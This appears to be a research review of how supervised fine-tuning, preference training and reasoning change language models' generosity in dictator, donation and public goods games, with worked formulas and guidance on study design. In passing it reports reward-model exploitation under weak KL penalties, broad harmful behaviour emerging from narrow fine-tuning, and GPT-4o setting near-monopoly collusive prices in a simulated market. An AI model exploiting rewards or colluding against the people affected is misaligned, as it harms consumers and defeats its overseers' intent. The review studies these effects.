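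There are good reasons to expect the responses to differ. Even the two Llama 3.1 assistants reacted to the introvert persona in opposite ways. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that prompting a small Qwen3 model to feel sad made it give more in the dictator game when it reasoned in writing before answering. Across their tasks, emotional prompts had less reliable effects on models that answered without such reasoning. The study did not compare training stages, but later stages often teach models to reason this way, which might make them more responsive to emotional prompts.

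In the extreme case, a base model answers nearly at random and gives 50% on average, whatever the prompt. If its assistant version behaved like Llama 4 Scout, the measured effect of post-training would be about −49 points with the adviser prompt and −4 with the first-person prompt. That difference would come entirely from how the assistant responds to the wording.

No published study seems to have given several wordings of the same giving game to successive training checkpoints of one model. The closest is the public goods test in which Liu and colleagues hid the history of play. The average effect of the training stages after SFT changed sign depending on whether the model was told that the round was the last or that more were likely. The reversal could be chance, and the two prompts describe different situations rather than rewording the same one.

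The drop in cooperation from base to SFT models seems more robust than the changes after SFT. With forty rounds of history visible, the average SFT model cooperated less than the average base model in 66 of the 68 payoff settings Liu and colleagues used for two-option games, so the direction of the change doesn't depend on a particular choice of costs and benefits. It could still depend on the wording, because changing the numbers in a description is a much milder test than rewriting it.

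## How could training raise or lower giving?

Preference training can raise or lower giving because it makes high-scoring answers more likely, whatever they contain. The model will split evenly more often if an even split scores best, and give less if keeping every point does. Most experiments that could show which happens in practice are indirect, because they used an unusual reward or measured something other than giving.

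### How a reward changes the odds of each answer

RLHF tries to raise the average reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, write the quantity to maximise as:

average reward − β × KL(new model, old model)

The KL divergence measures how far the new model has moved from the old one. It is the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old probability, averaged over the answers the new model gives. It is zero when the two models are identical. The number β (beta) sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the old model. The old model is normally the SFT model, so this account covers only preference training and can't explain the fall of about 40 points in donations that came with SFT.

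This problem has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the best new model gives each answer this probability:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Here exp is the exponential function, and Z is the sum of old probability × exp(reward / β) over all possible answers. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

This solution is the best one because the quantity to maximise can be rewritten as β log Z − β × KL(new model, target), where the target is the right-hand side of the formula. The new model doesn't affect the first term, and the second term lowers the total unless the new model matches the target exactly. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs, with the old model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

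Take an invented SFT model that plays the dictator game with 100 points. It gives 0, 20, 50 or 100 points with probabilities 0.30, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.15, which makes an average gift of 36.5. Now let the even split score higher than the other three answers, which all score the same, and let that advantage divided by β equal 4. (Only differences in reward matter, since adding the same amount to every score changes nothing.)

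Multiplying the even split's weight by exp(4), about 54.6, raises it from 0.35 to 19.11, while the other weights stay at 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. The weights add up to 19.76, so the model splits evenly 96.7% of the time and gives 49.3 points on average. If keeping everything has the same advantage instead, the model does so 95.9% of the time and gives 2.1 points on average.

| Advantage divided by β | Average gift if the even split scores best | Average gift if keeping everything scores best |
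|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 41.6 | 24.1 |
| 2 | 45.8 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 49.3 | 2.1 |

An advantage of 4 sounds large, but it may come from a weak preference among the raters. Reward models usually assume that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(reward of B − reward of A))

If 60% of raters prefer the even split to any other answer, the reward difference is about 0.4. With β at 0.1, the even split has an advantage of 4, so the model chooses it almost every time. With β at 0.5, the advantage is only 0.8 and the average gift rises to about 41.

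Two raters picked at random would agree on that comparison just 52% of the time. For agreement in practice, Korbak and colleagues cite rates of 68% and 72% from two influential projects, and note that most RLHF studies had recruited their raters from the United States or Southeast Asia. A model could therefore end up almost always giving an answer about sharing that only a slight majority of a fairly narrow group prefers.

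### Where the model starts

Training can also lower giving if raters reward fairness. For example, a model might give all 100 points 70% of the time, 50 points 20% of the time, 20 points 5% of the time, and nothing 5% of the time, for an average of 81 points. If the reward gives the even split an advantage of 4, the average gift drops to 53 points.

How much a reward can raise the rate of a rare answer also depends on the starting rate. In the long donation games, OLMo-3's SFT model donated 0.4% of the time and Zephyr's 27%. If these rates are accurate, an advantage of 4 for donating would raise OLMo-3's rate to only 18%, but Zephyr's to 95%. The same preference data could therefore seem to have a weak effect in one lineage and a huge one in another.

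RLHF and DPO have the same ideal solution, so the formula gives no reason to expect them to affect giving differently. Actual training only approximates that solution, though. A small β, which means a weak penalty, lets a model move far from its starting point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, warns that too weak a penalty lets a model exploit errors in the reward model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that training with a small β can drive a model towards a single acceptable answer even when the formula would preserve several.

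In the dictator example, suppose giving 50 and giving 100 earn equally high scores and β is close to zero. The formula keeps the old ratio of 7 to 3 between them, so the average gift is 65. A model that collapsed onto one answer would give either 50 or 100, and the raters' preferences wouldn't determine which.

### What preference data seem to reward

RLHF might raise giving if raters like tact and fairness, which is the idea behind Araujo and Uhlig's conjecture about politeness. The closest evidence on ordinary preference training comes from *Inside you are many wolves* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study of politeness. The researchers gave language models short scenes in which, for instance, someone asks a friend how their cake tasted. The prompt stated the friend's real opinion, from one to five stars, and the model picked one of eight replies, such as "amazing" or "not terrible".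 The researchers then fitted a model of polite speech to these choices to estimate how much weight each language model put on telling the truth and on making the listener feel good.

They trained two small models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, on two sets of comparisons. Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains human judgements that emphasise helpfulness and harmlessness, while UltraFeedback contains synthetic judgements on a wider range of instructions. They ran both DPO and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, on each combination of model and dataset, and tested the models at regular intervals during training.

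Both models put more weight on the listener's feelings after training on HH-RLHF than after training on UltraFeedback. The difference was clearest with PPO, where the same reward model scored the answers for both datasets. In those runs, the difference must have come from the prompts or from a round of SFT on the preferred answers that preceded PPO, so it does not show that kinder raters make kinder models.

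The largest shifts in all the estimated weights came in the first quarter of preference training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset or training method. If giving behaves the same way, a short run of preference training would reveal most of its effect, and a result from one starting model would not reliably predict the result from another.

Murthy and colleagues started from Instruct models, which had already been post-trained, so the lasting influence of the starting model includes the effects of that earlier training. Their experiment shows that ordinary preference training can change how a model trades honesty against kindness in conversation. This is only suggestive about giving money, because the model gives up nothing in the game when it chooses a kind word.

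### Textbook answers

Post-training might instead lower giving by making models favor the standard solution in game theory textbooks. This is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own. For players who care only about their own money, that means giving nothing in the dictator game or a one-shot donation game.

Shapira and colleagues found that aligned models were somewhat closer to equilibrium than their base models. They tested their pairs of base and aligned models on 2,416 one-shot games, each with two players and two options, and compared the probability that a model assigned to an option with the option's probability in equilibrium. The average correlation was 0.28 for base models and 0.41 for aligned models, and the aligned model was closer to equilibrium in 59 of 76 pairs.

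The aligned models' choices correlated more strongly with the equilibrium than the other models' did, but human choices in the same games correlated more strongly still, at 0.62. The aligned models may have interpreted the payoffs more accurately or answered less randomly, since random answers weaken the correlation. That is a simpler explanation than a bias toward textbook answers.

The games also covered 12 types, and many of them don't pit self-interest against cooperation. In a harmony game, for example, the selfish choice is also best for the other player. A closer match to equilibrium across all 12 types is therefore weak evidence of whether a model would give up money. In the prisoner's dilemma, where self-interest and cooperation do conflict, aligned models predicted people's behavior better in 57 of 71 pairs. But this measure is again a correlation, so a model that overestimated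 cooperation by 20 points in every game would score as well as one that was right.

Shapira and colleagues' explanation of their results also contains a tension. They argue that training makes models "normative" and that raters approve of cooperative and fair answers, but they measure normative behaviour partly by closeness to equilibrium, which in a prisoner's dilemma means refusing to cooperate. In games about giving money, raters would approve of generosity while the equilibrium is to give little or nothing, so a model could become more normative by giving either more or less.

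In repeated games, base models predicted people better than aligned models only once the players had some history. In bargaining, aligned models predicted the first round better in 61 pairs and worse in 32, but from the second round onwards they did better in 4 and worse in 82. The researchers' explanation is that people retaliate and return favours in ways that raters wouldn't endorse, and training makes models less likely to expect this. The same change might also affect how models play, since Liu and colleagues found that trained models also responded differently to a long history.

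Binz and colleagues studied a much broader range of behaviour using Psych-201, a dataset of about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. They report the loss of accuracy after post-training as Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. The loss averaged 0.11 for instruction-trained models and 0.14 for reasoning models. These losses are small but appeared in almost every comparison. The loss has grown in newer models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

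These figures seem to conflict with the aligned models' success in one-shot games. This may be partly because Binz and colleagues gave the models transcripts of whole experimental sessions, so a model usually had a participant's earlier answers to learn from, as in the later rounds of a repeated game. Confident errors also worsen a model's score in their study, but they don't necessarily lower a correlation across games.

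The researchers also tested whether post-training only makes models less random. If so, a model's most likely answer would stay the same and would match people's choices as often as before. It matched them less often, so training must also have changed which answers were most likely. This counts against reduced randomness as the explanation for every effect of post-training. Reduced randomness could still explain changes in giving, because the experiments included tasks very different from sharing money, such as recognising English words.

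Further training can also make a model more like people. The developers of a model called Centaur fine-tuned it on human answers from part of the dataset, and it then predicted people better on tasks outside its training, by an average d of 0.28. An assistant that always splits the money evenly would presumably have to give less to imitate people well, so even training a model to act like people could reduce giving.

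Both of these large studies measured prediction, and neither separated preference training from SFT, so they can't show that RLHF changes how much a model gives.

### Writing out the reasoning

There is more direct evidence that reasoning before an answer reduces giving. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o play the public goods game 100 times in each of several conditions, with no change to the model's training. When it answered immediately, it contributed in 96% of trials. This rate fell by roughly 60% when the prompt required five or six reasoning steps first, and it was 33% with 15 steps. Asking the model to review and revise its first answer also cut contributions by more than half.

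The researchers then compared five pairs of assistants with and without built-in reasoning. The table shows the average gift in the dictator game and the percentage of trials in which the model contributed in the public goods game.

| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Dictator gift without | With | Public goods without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 49.6 | 42.0 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 47.3 | 29.7 | 100 | 2 |
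| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 48.8 | 27.6 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 41.0 | 32.1 | 99 | 93 |
| Qwen3-30B / with extended thinking | 50.0 | 9.9 | 64 | 0 |

Gifts in the dictator game fell in all five pairs, by 19 points on average. The first three pairs are separate releases that may differ in other ways. Each of the last two pairs compares one model with its reasoning mode off and on. Turning reasoning on lowered gifts by 9 and 40 points, and a difference in training can't explain those drops.

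The public goods figures are a little less reliable because the researchers didn't randomise the order of the two options. A preference for the first option would have inflated contributions, and reasoning might have weakened both that preference and the model's generosity. The dictator game avoids this problem because the model named an amount.

The reasoning models usually gave about as much as people do, or more. Four of the five gave between 28% and 42%, while the versions without reasoning mostly gave half. DeepSeek-R1 gave 28% here but almost nothing in the dictator game run by Polachek and colleagues, who told it in the prompt that the smallest gift would earn the most.

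This suggests how later training could lower giving without rewarding selfishness. If reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding teaches a model a habit of reasoning that it also applies when dividing money, the model may calculate its own payoff instead of splitting the sum evenly, as it would have before. That training isn't RLHF, but RLHF could have the same side effect if raters like answers that show their reasoning.

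In an invented example, an SFT model writes out a calculation 30% of the time and gives 10 points on average when it does. The rest of the time it answers straight away and gives 45 on average, so its overall average is 34.5. Raters like the calculations and don't care about the amount given, and the resulting reward advantage for calculating, divided by β, is 2. Under the formula, training raises the share of answers with a calculation to 76% and lowers the average gift to 18.4 points.

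Training could just as well raise giving if raters favoured explanations that appeal to fairness. Li and Shirado tested only finished assistants. Their results show that reasoning reduces giving in these models and make it plausible that training for reasoning does too, but they don't show that ordinary RLHF does. The politeness study found a similar pattern among commercial models, whose reasoning versions leaned more towards appearing informative and less towards appearing kind, by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

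### Training on games directly

For a single prompt considered alone, the reward formula implies that giving won't change unless the reward model scores some amounts, or some kinds of reply, higher than others. But in a real model the same parameters produce every answer, so training on one task can change behaviour on another. Jiao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on prisoner's dilemma payoffs made a model more selfish in the dictator game. The change also appeared in Social Value Orientation, a standard measure of how someone weighs their own outcomes against another person's, and in a questionnaire about narcissism.

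The result of training depends on the opponent as well as the reward. Suppose two players each get 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. Over ten rounds against someone who always cooperates, a model that always defects earns 50 points and one that always cooperates earns 30. Against someone who starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, always defecting earns only 14 points, while always cooperating still earns 30. Rewarding a model for its own payoff could therefore teach it to cooperate if its opponent retaliated.

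In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe a more general form of this spillover, in which training on one narrow task leads to harmful behaviour well beyond it. They write that many aspects of the effect remain unexplained. Their findings suggest that preference training might affect giving even if the comparisons never mention money, but they don't show whether giving would rise or fall.

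Supervised fine-tuning can also shift how a model plays in a chosen direction. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GPT-4o on small sets of synthetic examples, which contained solutions to games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the reasoning behind them. One version learned from solutions for *homo economicus*, an imaginary player who maximises their own payoff, and the other from solutions for *homo moralis*, who also considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

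Before this training, GPT-4o cooperated more than a payoff-maximising player would and responded little to incentives. Afterwards, each version played more consistently with its intended preferences. The differences carried over to new settings, including a simulated market with two sellers. When the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, the original GPT-4o set the highest prices, close to monopoly levels, and the moral version set the lowest.

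Lu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's tendency to put others first in another of their tests may come from general training to be helpful and harmless. They had no base model to compare it with, so this is a guess. Their own training shows that SFT can make the same model more or less self-interested, depending on the examples. But it didn't use human comparisons or ordinary assistant data, so it doesn't show what the usual SFT and RLHF stages do.

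Training a model to be moral in the sense of *homo moralis* wouldn't necessarily make it give more. In the usual definition, from the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, a player puts a weight of 1 − κ on their actual payoff and κ on the payoff they would get if everyone followed the same rule. Suppose a donor pays 0.6 points and two others receive 0.6 each. The player loses 0.6 by donating, but is 0.6 better off if everyone donates than if nobody does. This player donates whenever κ is above one half, so training that raised κ but left it below one half wouldn't lead them to donate.

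In the dictator game, by contrast, a rule of giving more makes nobody better off on average. If each player is equally likely to be the dictator and everyone gives p points out of 100, a player keeps 100 − p half the time and receives p the other half, which averages 50 whatever p is. The player's best gift is therefore zero for any κ below 1. A model that had learned these preferences perfectly could donate every time in the donation game and still keep all 100 points as a dictator.

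## Does giving in a game show that a model is prosocial?

Training that changes how much a model gives in a game doesn't necessarily change how prosocial it is, because "prosocial" describes someone who tends to benefit others in many different situations. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) points out that researchers trust simple giving tasks in people because the scores are reliable and predict choices with real stakes. It isn't safe to assume that a language model's scores have either property.

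Suppose an experiment found that RLHF lowered a model's gift in the dictator game from 40% to 30%, and that the drop held across several wordings and wasn't noise. The model would be less prosocial in the usual sense only if it also gave less, or took more, in other situations. There are also reasons to doubt that the original gift reflected generosity.

### Imaginary money

A model that gives away 50 of its 100 points makes no sacrifice, because it had no use for the points. Johnson and Obradovich tried to make the stakes real by paying models in tokens that buy the developer's services, but it is hard to see how a model would benefit from those either.

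A better reply is to drop the idea of sacrifice and treat the game as a measure of how a model weighs one party's payoff against another's. That weighting matters when an assistant acts for someone, such as when it negotiates a contract or divides a budget. The people affected will care about the division, not whether the assistant felt a loss. But this reading supports claims only about the model's choices, and a model may choose differently when the money belongs to someone else, as Llama 3.3 did when it advised a human user.

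The money is imaginary for every checkpoint, so that fact doesn't easily explain why two checkpoints give different amounts. It could if training changed how a model describes itself. A model that has learned to say it is an AI with no need for money might give everything away for that reason, without any greater concern for the recipient.

### Recalled answers

The dictator game appears in many textbooks and papers, so a model may answer "50" from memory, as it would complete a familiar quotation. *LogitTrace* (2025), a study of how to detect leaked test questions, notes that outsiders usually can't verify whether an item was in a model's training data. It instead treats a text as memorised if the model gives it a high probability, clearly above that of the alternatives. This test may work for a long passage, but a model that had learned to share evenly would also give "50" a high probability.

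A comparison with unpublished material is more useful. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), which is about geography, not games, tested whether two models had memorised published descriptions of places by asking them to pick out the original text from altered versions. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. One model, Jev-1.14, picked the original 28.6% of the time when the descriptions had been published and 30.6% of the time when they had not, so its preference for the originals must have come from the style of the text rather than from memory.

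A researcher could do the same with giving by writing new games with the payoffs of a dictator game but none of its usual wording. The currency trades that Cook and colleagues used come close to this, though they also removed the ordinary reasons for sharing. Abels and colleagues instead generated 500 random scenarios for each of three games, varying the payoffs, the number of rounds, the players' starting wealth and the partner's behaviour. The answers to most of these can't have been in a model's training data, although the model may still recognise the type of game and recall what players usually do.

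Recall also does not easily explain why giving would change between training stages, since all the checkpoints come from the same base model and share its training text. Training could still change which remembered answer the model gives. If the base model repeats the typical experimental result and the assistant repeats the textbook solution, giving would fall from about 28% to zero.

A model can be genuinely prosocial even if it learned from text that it should share, since people also learn this from others. If the model applies the rule to unfamiliar problems, the source of the rule matters little.

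### Generous in one task, selfish in the next

Abels and colleagues tested whether a model's choices in simple giving tasks predict what it does in games. Three assistants of similar size, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, each completed ten established tasks for measuring preferences and five that the researchers designed. Each task is a small allocation problem rather than a question about attitudes. In some, the model chooses between two ways to split tokens with a passive recipient, much as in a dictator game. In others, it divides tokens between itself and an environmental cause.

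The same models then played three games with one partner, for one to five rounds. Each player received 10 new tokens per round. The first was a public goods game. In the second, the collective-risk dilemma, players may lose some of what they kept if their combined contributions are too small. In the third, they draw on a shared resource that can run out. The partner followed a fixed rule stated in the prompt, such as copying the model's last move. Choices also had environmental consequences, which never affected anyone's earnings.

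To compare the two settings, the researchers assumed that a model values an outcome like this, apart from a fixed scaling:

value = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − e × payoff gap + v × environmental outcome

Here, a is the altruism estimate. A value of 0 means that only the model's own payoff counts, 1 means that only its partner's counts, and 0.5 means that both count equally. The other letters are the weights on money, inequality and the environment.

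If we ignore inequality and the environment, a model should give up one token to bring its partner k tokens whenever a × k is greater than 1 − a, where a is the weight on the partner's payoff and 1 − a is the weight on the model's own. If a is 0.5, k only has to be above 1. If a is 0.05, k has to be above 19. In a public goods game where each contributed token returns 0.75 tokens to each player, the contributor loses 0.25 and the partner gains 0.75. That makes k equal to 3, so a model should contribute in the last round if a is above 0.25.

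A model may also contribute little because it plans badly or answers at random. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated the model's preferences along with habits such as how far ahead it planned, whether it tended to repeat its last move, and how often it chose an option regardless of its value. This is one of the few attempts to separate generosity from noise, which is needed to interpret the base-model results.

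The altruism estimate was about one half for all three models in the choice tasks but close to zero in every game. The weight on the environment was also high in the choice tasks and much lower in the games. Bad planning can't fully explain the gap, because the gap persisted in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for. In that round, all three models earned more for themselves than the choice tasks predicted. The difference was largest for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where their partners ended up with little.

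Inequality had almost no weight in either setting, which seems to conflict with the strong aversion to inequality that Cook and colleagues estimated from dictator games. However, both the models and the choices they were offered were different. The total is fixed in an ordinary dictator game, so a player with a = 0.5 and no aversion to inequality would be indifferent between all divisions. Many of the choice tasks also varied the total, and in those the models seemed to favour a larger combined payoff, whoever received it.

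The contrast between tasks and games could have causes other than strategy. A model may be less generous to a partner who follows a fixed rule and has tokens of their own. The paper also specifies low reasoning effort for the choice tasks but doesn't state the reasoning effort for the games. If the models reasoned more in the games, Li and Shirado's results suggest that this alone could have lowered their giving. The wording of the games could also have contributed, since each game had only one version.

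Results did carry over from one game to another. A statistical model fitted to a language model's choices in one game usually predicted its choices in another at least as accurately as a benchmark based on the language model's instructions and the assumption of perfect play. But the language models in that test were instructed what to value, so the predictions may have succeeded partly because the models followed the same instructions in each game.

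### Told to earn points

A model may also give little because it is following instructions. In the long matches, Liu and colleagues told the models in the prompt that the players' goal was a high long-run payoff. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches models to follow instructions. If the base models ignored that sentence and the SFT models acted on it, donations would fall sharply without the models having become more selfish. Nobody has measured how much of the 40-point fall this explains.

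A few sentences of instruction can move a model across almost the whole altruism scale. Abels and colleagues also gave their models 24 different descriptions of what to care about. The average altruism estimated in the games was 0.052 when the description implied 0, and 0.929 when it implied 1.

The near-zero estimates came from a control condition with no such description, so these models acted selfishly without being told to. This is the best available reply to the objection, but it is incomplete because the paper doesn't print the full game prompts. The models were also shown their earnings so far after each round, which may have led them to treat raising that total as their task.

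### Judging a division and choosing one

A model may have high standards of fairness and still not give anything up. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 150 people on problems in which four pirates divide ten items of treasure. Each player was one of the pirates and learned what each item was worth to them. Some players had to say whether their share was acceptable, while others could keep it or swap with another pirate.

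In one example, a player values the whole treasure at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket, which the player values at $73 together. This share is proportional because it is worth at least a quarter of the total, or $59, to the player. The player may still prefer someone else's bundle, in which case the share is not envy-free.

The models were stricter than people about whether a share was acceptable. People said yes 73% of the time, and the seven main models said yes between 25% and 63% of the time. The newest, GPT-5.6-Terra, said yes 30% of the time. Most models accepted envy-free shares more often than people did, but accepted shares that met only weaker standards less often. However, the models were judging their own shares, and refusing a share as too small is closer to turning down a low offer in an ultimatum game than to giving money away.

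The swaps are better evidence about giving. In one version, players knew how much the other pirates valued their own bundles and could see who would gain from a swap. Every model made more than 80% of the available swaps that left neither side worse off, while people made less than half. Most models never made a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense, but a substantial fraction of people did.

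The written reasoning of three of the models fits this difference. When asked whether a share was acceptable, they often checked it against a standard such as proportionality or envy-freeness. When asked whether to swap, their reasoning was mainly about their own payoff in 65% to 97% of cases, except when the division was envy-free. (Another language model sorted the reasoning into categories, and a second one's categories largely matched.) The choice of question therefore partly determined whether the reasoning addressed fairness.

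Han and colleagues also fine-tuned Phi-4 on the human answers. The tuned model then matched people better on the questions about acceptable shares, but mostly by repeating the most common human answer. Training could similarly teach a model to make approved statements about fairness without changing what it keeps for itself. The study tested no base models, so it doesn't show whether ordinary post-training has this effect.

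### Changing the numbers inside a model

The best evidence that giving reflects a general disposition comes from *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, which studied the internals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small assistant model. With a neutral prompt, the model gave 46.4% in the dictator game. It gave 49.1% when the prompt called it a "generous" decision maker and 22.1% when the prompt called it "selfish".

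As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers. The list is hard to interpret because any one number may help represent many unrelated ideas. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. A feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as equality or sadness.

They compared the model's internal numbers under the generous and selfish prompts to find features that accounted for the difference. To avoid depending on one wording, they repeated this with eight variations, such as $20 instead of $100 or "egoistic" instead of "selfish". They kept only the features that stood out in every comparison and always differed in the same direction, then selected the strongest 2,048, about 0.024% of the dictionary.

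To test whether features cause generous answers or only accompany them, the researchers reran the generous prompt and overwrote only selected features with their values from the selfish prompt. Overwriting 328 features that were relatively active in multi-step reasoning problems cut the gift by 10.3 points, a little over a third of the gap between the two prompts. Overwriting the same number of features chosen at random from the rest of the 2,048 changed it by only 0.6 points. Overwriting features in the selfish prompt with their values from the generous prompt raised giving.

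The researchers then combined 655 of the features into a single "steering vector", a fixed set of numbers that they could add to the model's internal state or subtract from it. With the neutral prompt, adding the vector moved gifts towards an even split, and subtracting it moved them towards zero.

The same vector also worked in other games without adjustment. Adding it raised contributions in a public goods game and offers in an ultimatum game, and subtracting it lowered them. In the trust game, the model invested 16.4% of its money normally, 43.2% with the vector added, and 2.8% with it subtracted. Answers to three short reasoning puzzles hardly changed, which suggests that the vector doesn't just make every number larger. That check is fairly weak, though, because each puzzle has one right answer, and if the model strongly favors that answer, the vector's effect may be too small to change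 it.

These results are good evidence that several games draw on some of the same internal mechanisms, but whether those mechanisms amount to concern for others is less clear. Adding the vector also raised the smallest ultimatum offer that the model would accept, and demanding more for oneself isn't generous. A rule of splitting evenly would explain both changes. Many of the features raised the probability of words such as "split" and "equal", or "zero" and "minimal". Altering these features changed giving substantially, while altering those linked to positive or negative feelings had little effect.

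Shared internal mechanisms don't guarantee similar behaviour either. Without steering, this model gave away 46.4% as a dictator, when it could expect nothing back, but sent only 16.4% as an investor. A consistently generous player would have sent more as an investor, because the other player would receive three times the amount sent and might return some of it.

### What "prosocial" can cover

A result in one game supports a claim only about that game unless someone shows that it generalizes. DPO lowered Zephyr's donations but raised its contributions in a public goods game, so it would be wrong to say that DPO made Zephyr less prosocial.

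A change in a model's behavior in one game sometimes carries over to others. Jiao and colleagues found that training on prisoner's dilemma payoffs also lowered gifts in the dictator game, and the steering vector changed choices in games that were not used to find it. Neither result shows how far the effects of ordinary preference training spread. If such training lowered giving in several games with different rules, we could reasonably describe the model's behavior as less prosocial, even without knowing whether it cares about anyone.

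## What evidence would show that preference training changes giving?

Researchers could measure how much giving usually changes during preference training by comparing checkpoints from before and after it in several lineages, using many prompts. To test whether the preferences caused the change, they could take one SFT model and repeat its preference training with different data. Both are feasible with open models, and the comparison takes little compute.

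### Comparing released checkpoints

The two checkpoints should come from immediately before and after preference training, because an unnoticed intermediate stage can easily make the comparison misleading. In one of the sycophancy tests described below, SmolLM3 scored 66% as a base model, 24.5% after an intermediate stage, and 53% after SFT. SFT more than doubled the score, but a comparison of only the base and SFT models would suggest that SFT lowered it. Starting from the SFT model also avoids many of the problems with base models.

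The lineages should come from different developers and use different preference data. OLMo-3 and Tülu-3 both come from the Allen Institute for AI, so together they provide somewhat weaker evidence than two independent lineages would. Lineages can also be linked through their SFT data, and this link is harder to remove. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that much open SFT data consists of answers from commercial assistants that had already been through preference training. A fall in giving after SFT could therefore be an indirect effect of another company's RLHF, and no comparison within the lineage would reveal it.

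The researcher should define a population of prompts and draw a random sample from it before collecting any answers, so that nobody can keep only the prompts that give an interesting result. For example, five sums of money, four descriptions of the recipient, three ways of stating the rules and two orders of the options make 120 prompts, from which the researcher could draw 20. All the prompts must also pose the same decision. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires variants of a prompt to share the task, the answer format and the amount of reasoning. By that standard, dividing one's own money and advising someone else are separate tasks and need separate results.

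The dictator game is the obvious first choice because there is human data to compare with, and a one-shot donation game would allow a comparison with existing results for the seven lineages. The researcher should report each game separately and name the main result beforehand. Both checkpoints should answer at temperature 1 with no truncation, and the researcher should run the checks for random answering on both.

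Studies should also report the share of unusable answers. If 3% of a checkpoint's answers are unusable, its average gift could be wrong by up to 3 points, which is nearly as large as the average fall in donations after SFT. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) handled this well in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They gave 13 checkpoints identical questions, both as plain text and in a chat template, and checked whether each model's most probable option matched the one it wrote. The options matched at least 98.5% of the time for all but two base models. They left a third base model out of the conversational results because it stopped answering with a letter.

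Results should be reported in percentage points. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that effect sizes can look artificially large because models' answers often vary less than people's. Suppose an SFT model gives an average of 50 points out of 100, and the same model gives 48 after preference training, both with a standard deviation of 1. The difference is two standard deviations, which would be an enormous effect in psychology, but giving has fallen by only 2 percentage points.

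### Why more answers to one prompt don't help

Repeating a prompt makes the result for that prompt more precise, but doesn't show what would happen with other prompts or lineages. Psychologists call a related mistake the fixed-effect fallacy, which means treating the items in an experiment as the only ones of interest when they are a sample. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) finds the same mistake in most studies of prompting.

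Suppose a study tests L lineages with P prompts and collects n answers to each prompt from each checkpoint. The variance of its estimated stage effect is:

variance = A²/L + B²/P + C²/(LP) + 2D²/(LPn)

A and B are the standard deviations of the stage effect between lineages and between prompts. C covers the remaining variation, which arises when a prompt changes the effect differently in different lineages. D is the standard deviation of a checkpoint's answers to the same prompt. The 2 appears because each effect is the difference between two checkpoints' averages. The square root of the variance is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true average effect.

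Assume that A is 7 points, B and C are each 10, and D is 30. Seven is about the spread between lineages that Liu and colleagues found in one-shot donation games, and 30 is the standard deviation of yes-or-no donations when a model donates 10% of the time. The two tens are guesses, because nobody has measured how much the stage effect varies with wording.

With one lineage, one prompt and 1,000 answers from each checkpoint, the variance is 49 + 100 + 100 + 1.8 = 250.8, and the standard error is almost 16 points. With seven lineages, 20 prompts and 50 answers to each prompt, the variance is 7 + 5 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 13, and the standard error is 3.6 points.

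| Lineages | Prompts | Answers to each prompt per checkpoint | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 15.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 15.8 |
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 7.8 |
| 7 | 1 | 1,000 | 11.0 |
| 7 | 20 | 50 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 100 | 10 | 2.9 |

The last two designs use the same number of answers, so it is better to spread them over more prompts.

A researcher who ignored lineages and prompts would calculate the standard error from the last term alone. For the first design, this gives 1.3 points instead of 15.8. A 95% interval based on it would contain the true average effect only 13% of the time. With 10,000 answers, that falls to 4%, because more answers narrow the interval without bringing its center closer to the true effect. In data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, Messing also found that the usual intervals contained the true value less often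 as the sample grew. In two other applications, the usual standard errors were less than half the correct size.

Wording may matter less than the assumptions suggest. In Messing's safety example, it accounted for less than 0.5% of the variation in scores. A small pilot study could measure B and C for giving if it measured how wording changes the difference between checkpoints, not just how much each checkpoint gives. Even if B and C were only 2 points each, a study of one lineage and one prompt would still have a standard error of nearly 8 points because of variation between lineages.

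The statistical model should let both the average level of giving and the effect of training vary between lineages and prompts. If only the average varies, the model treats the effect of training as the same everywhere, which makes the result look too certain.

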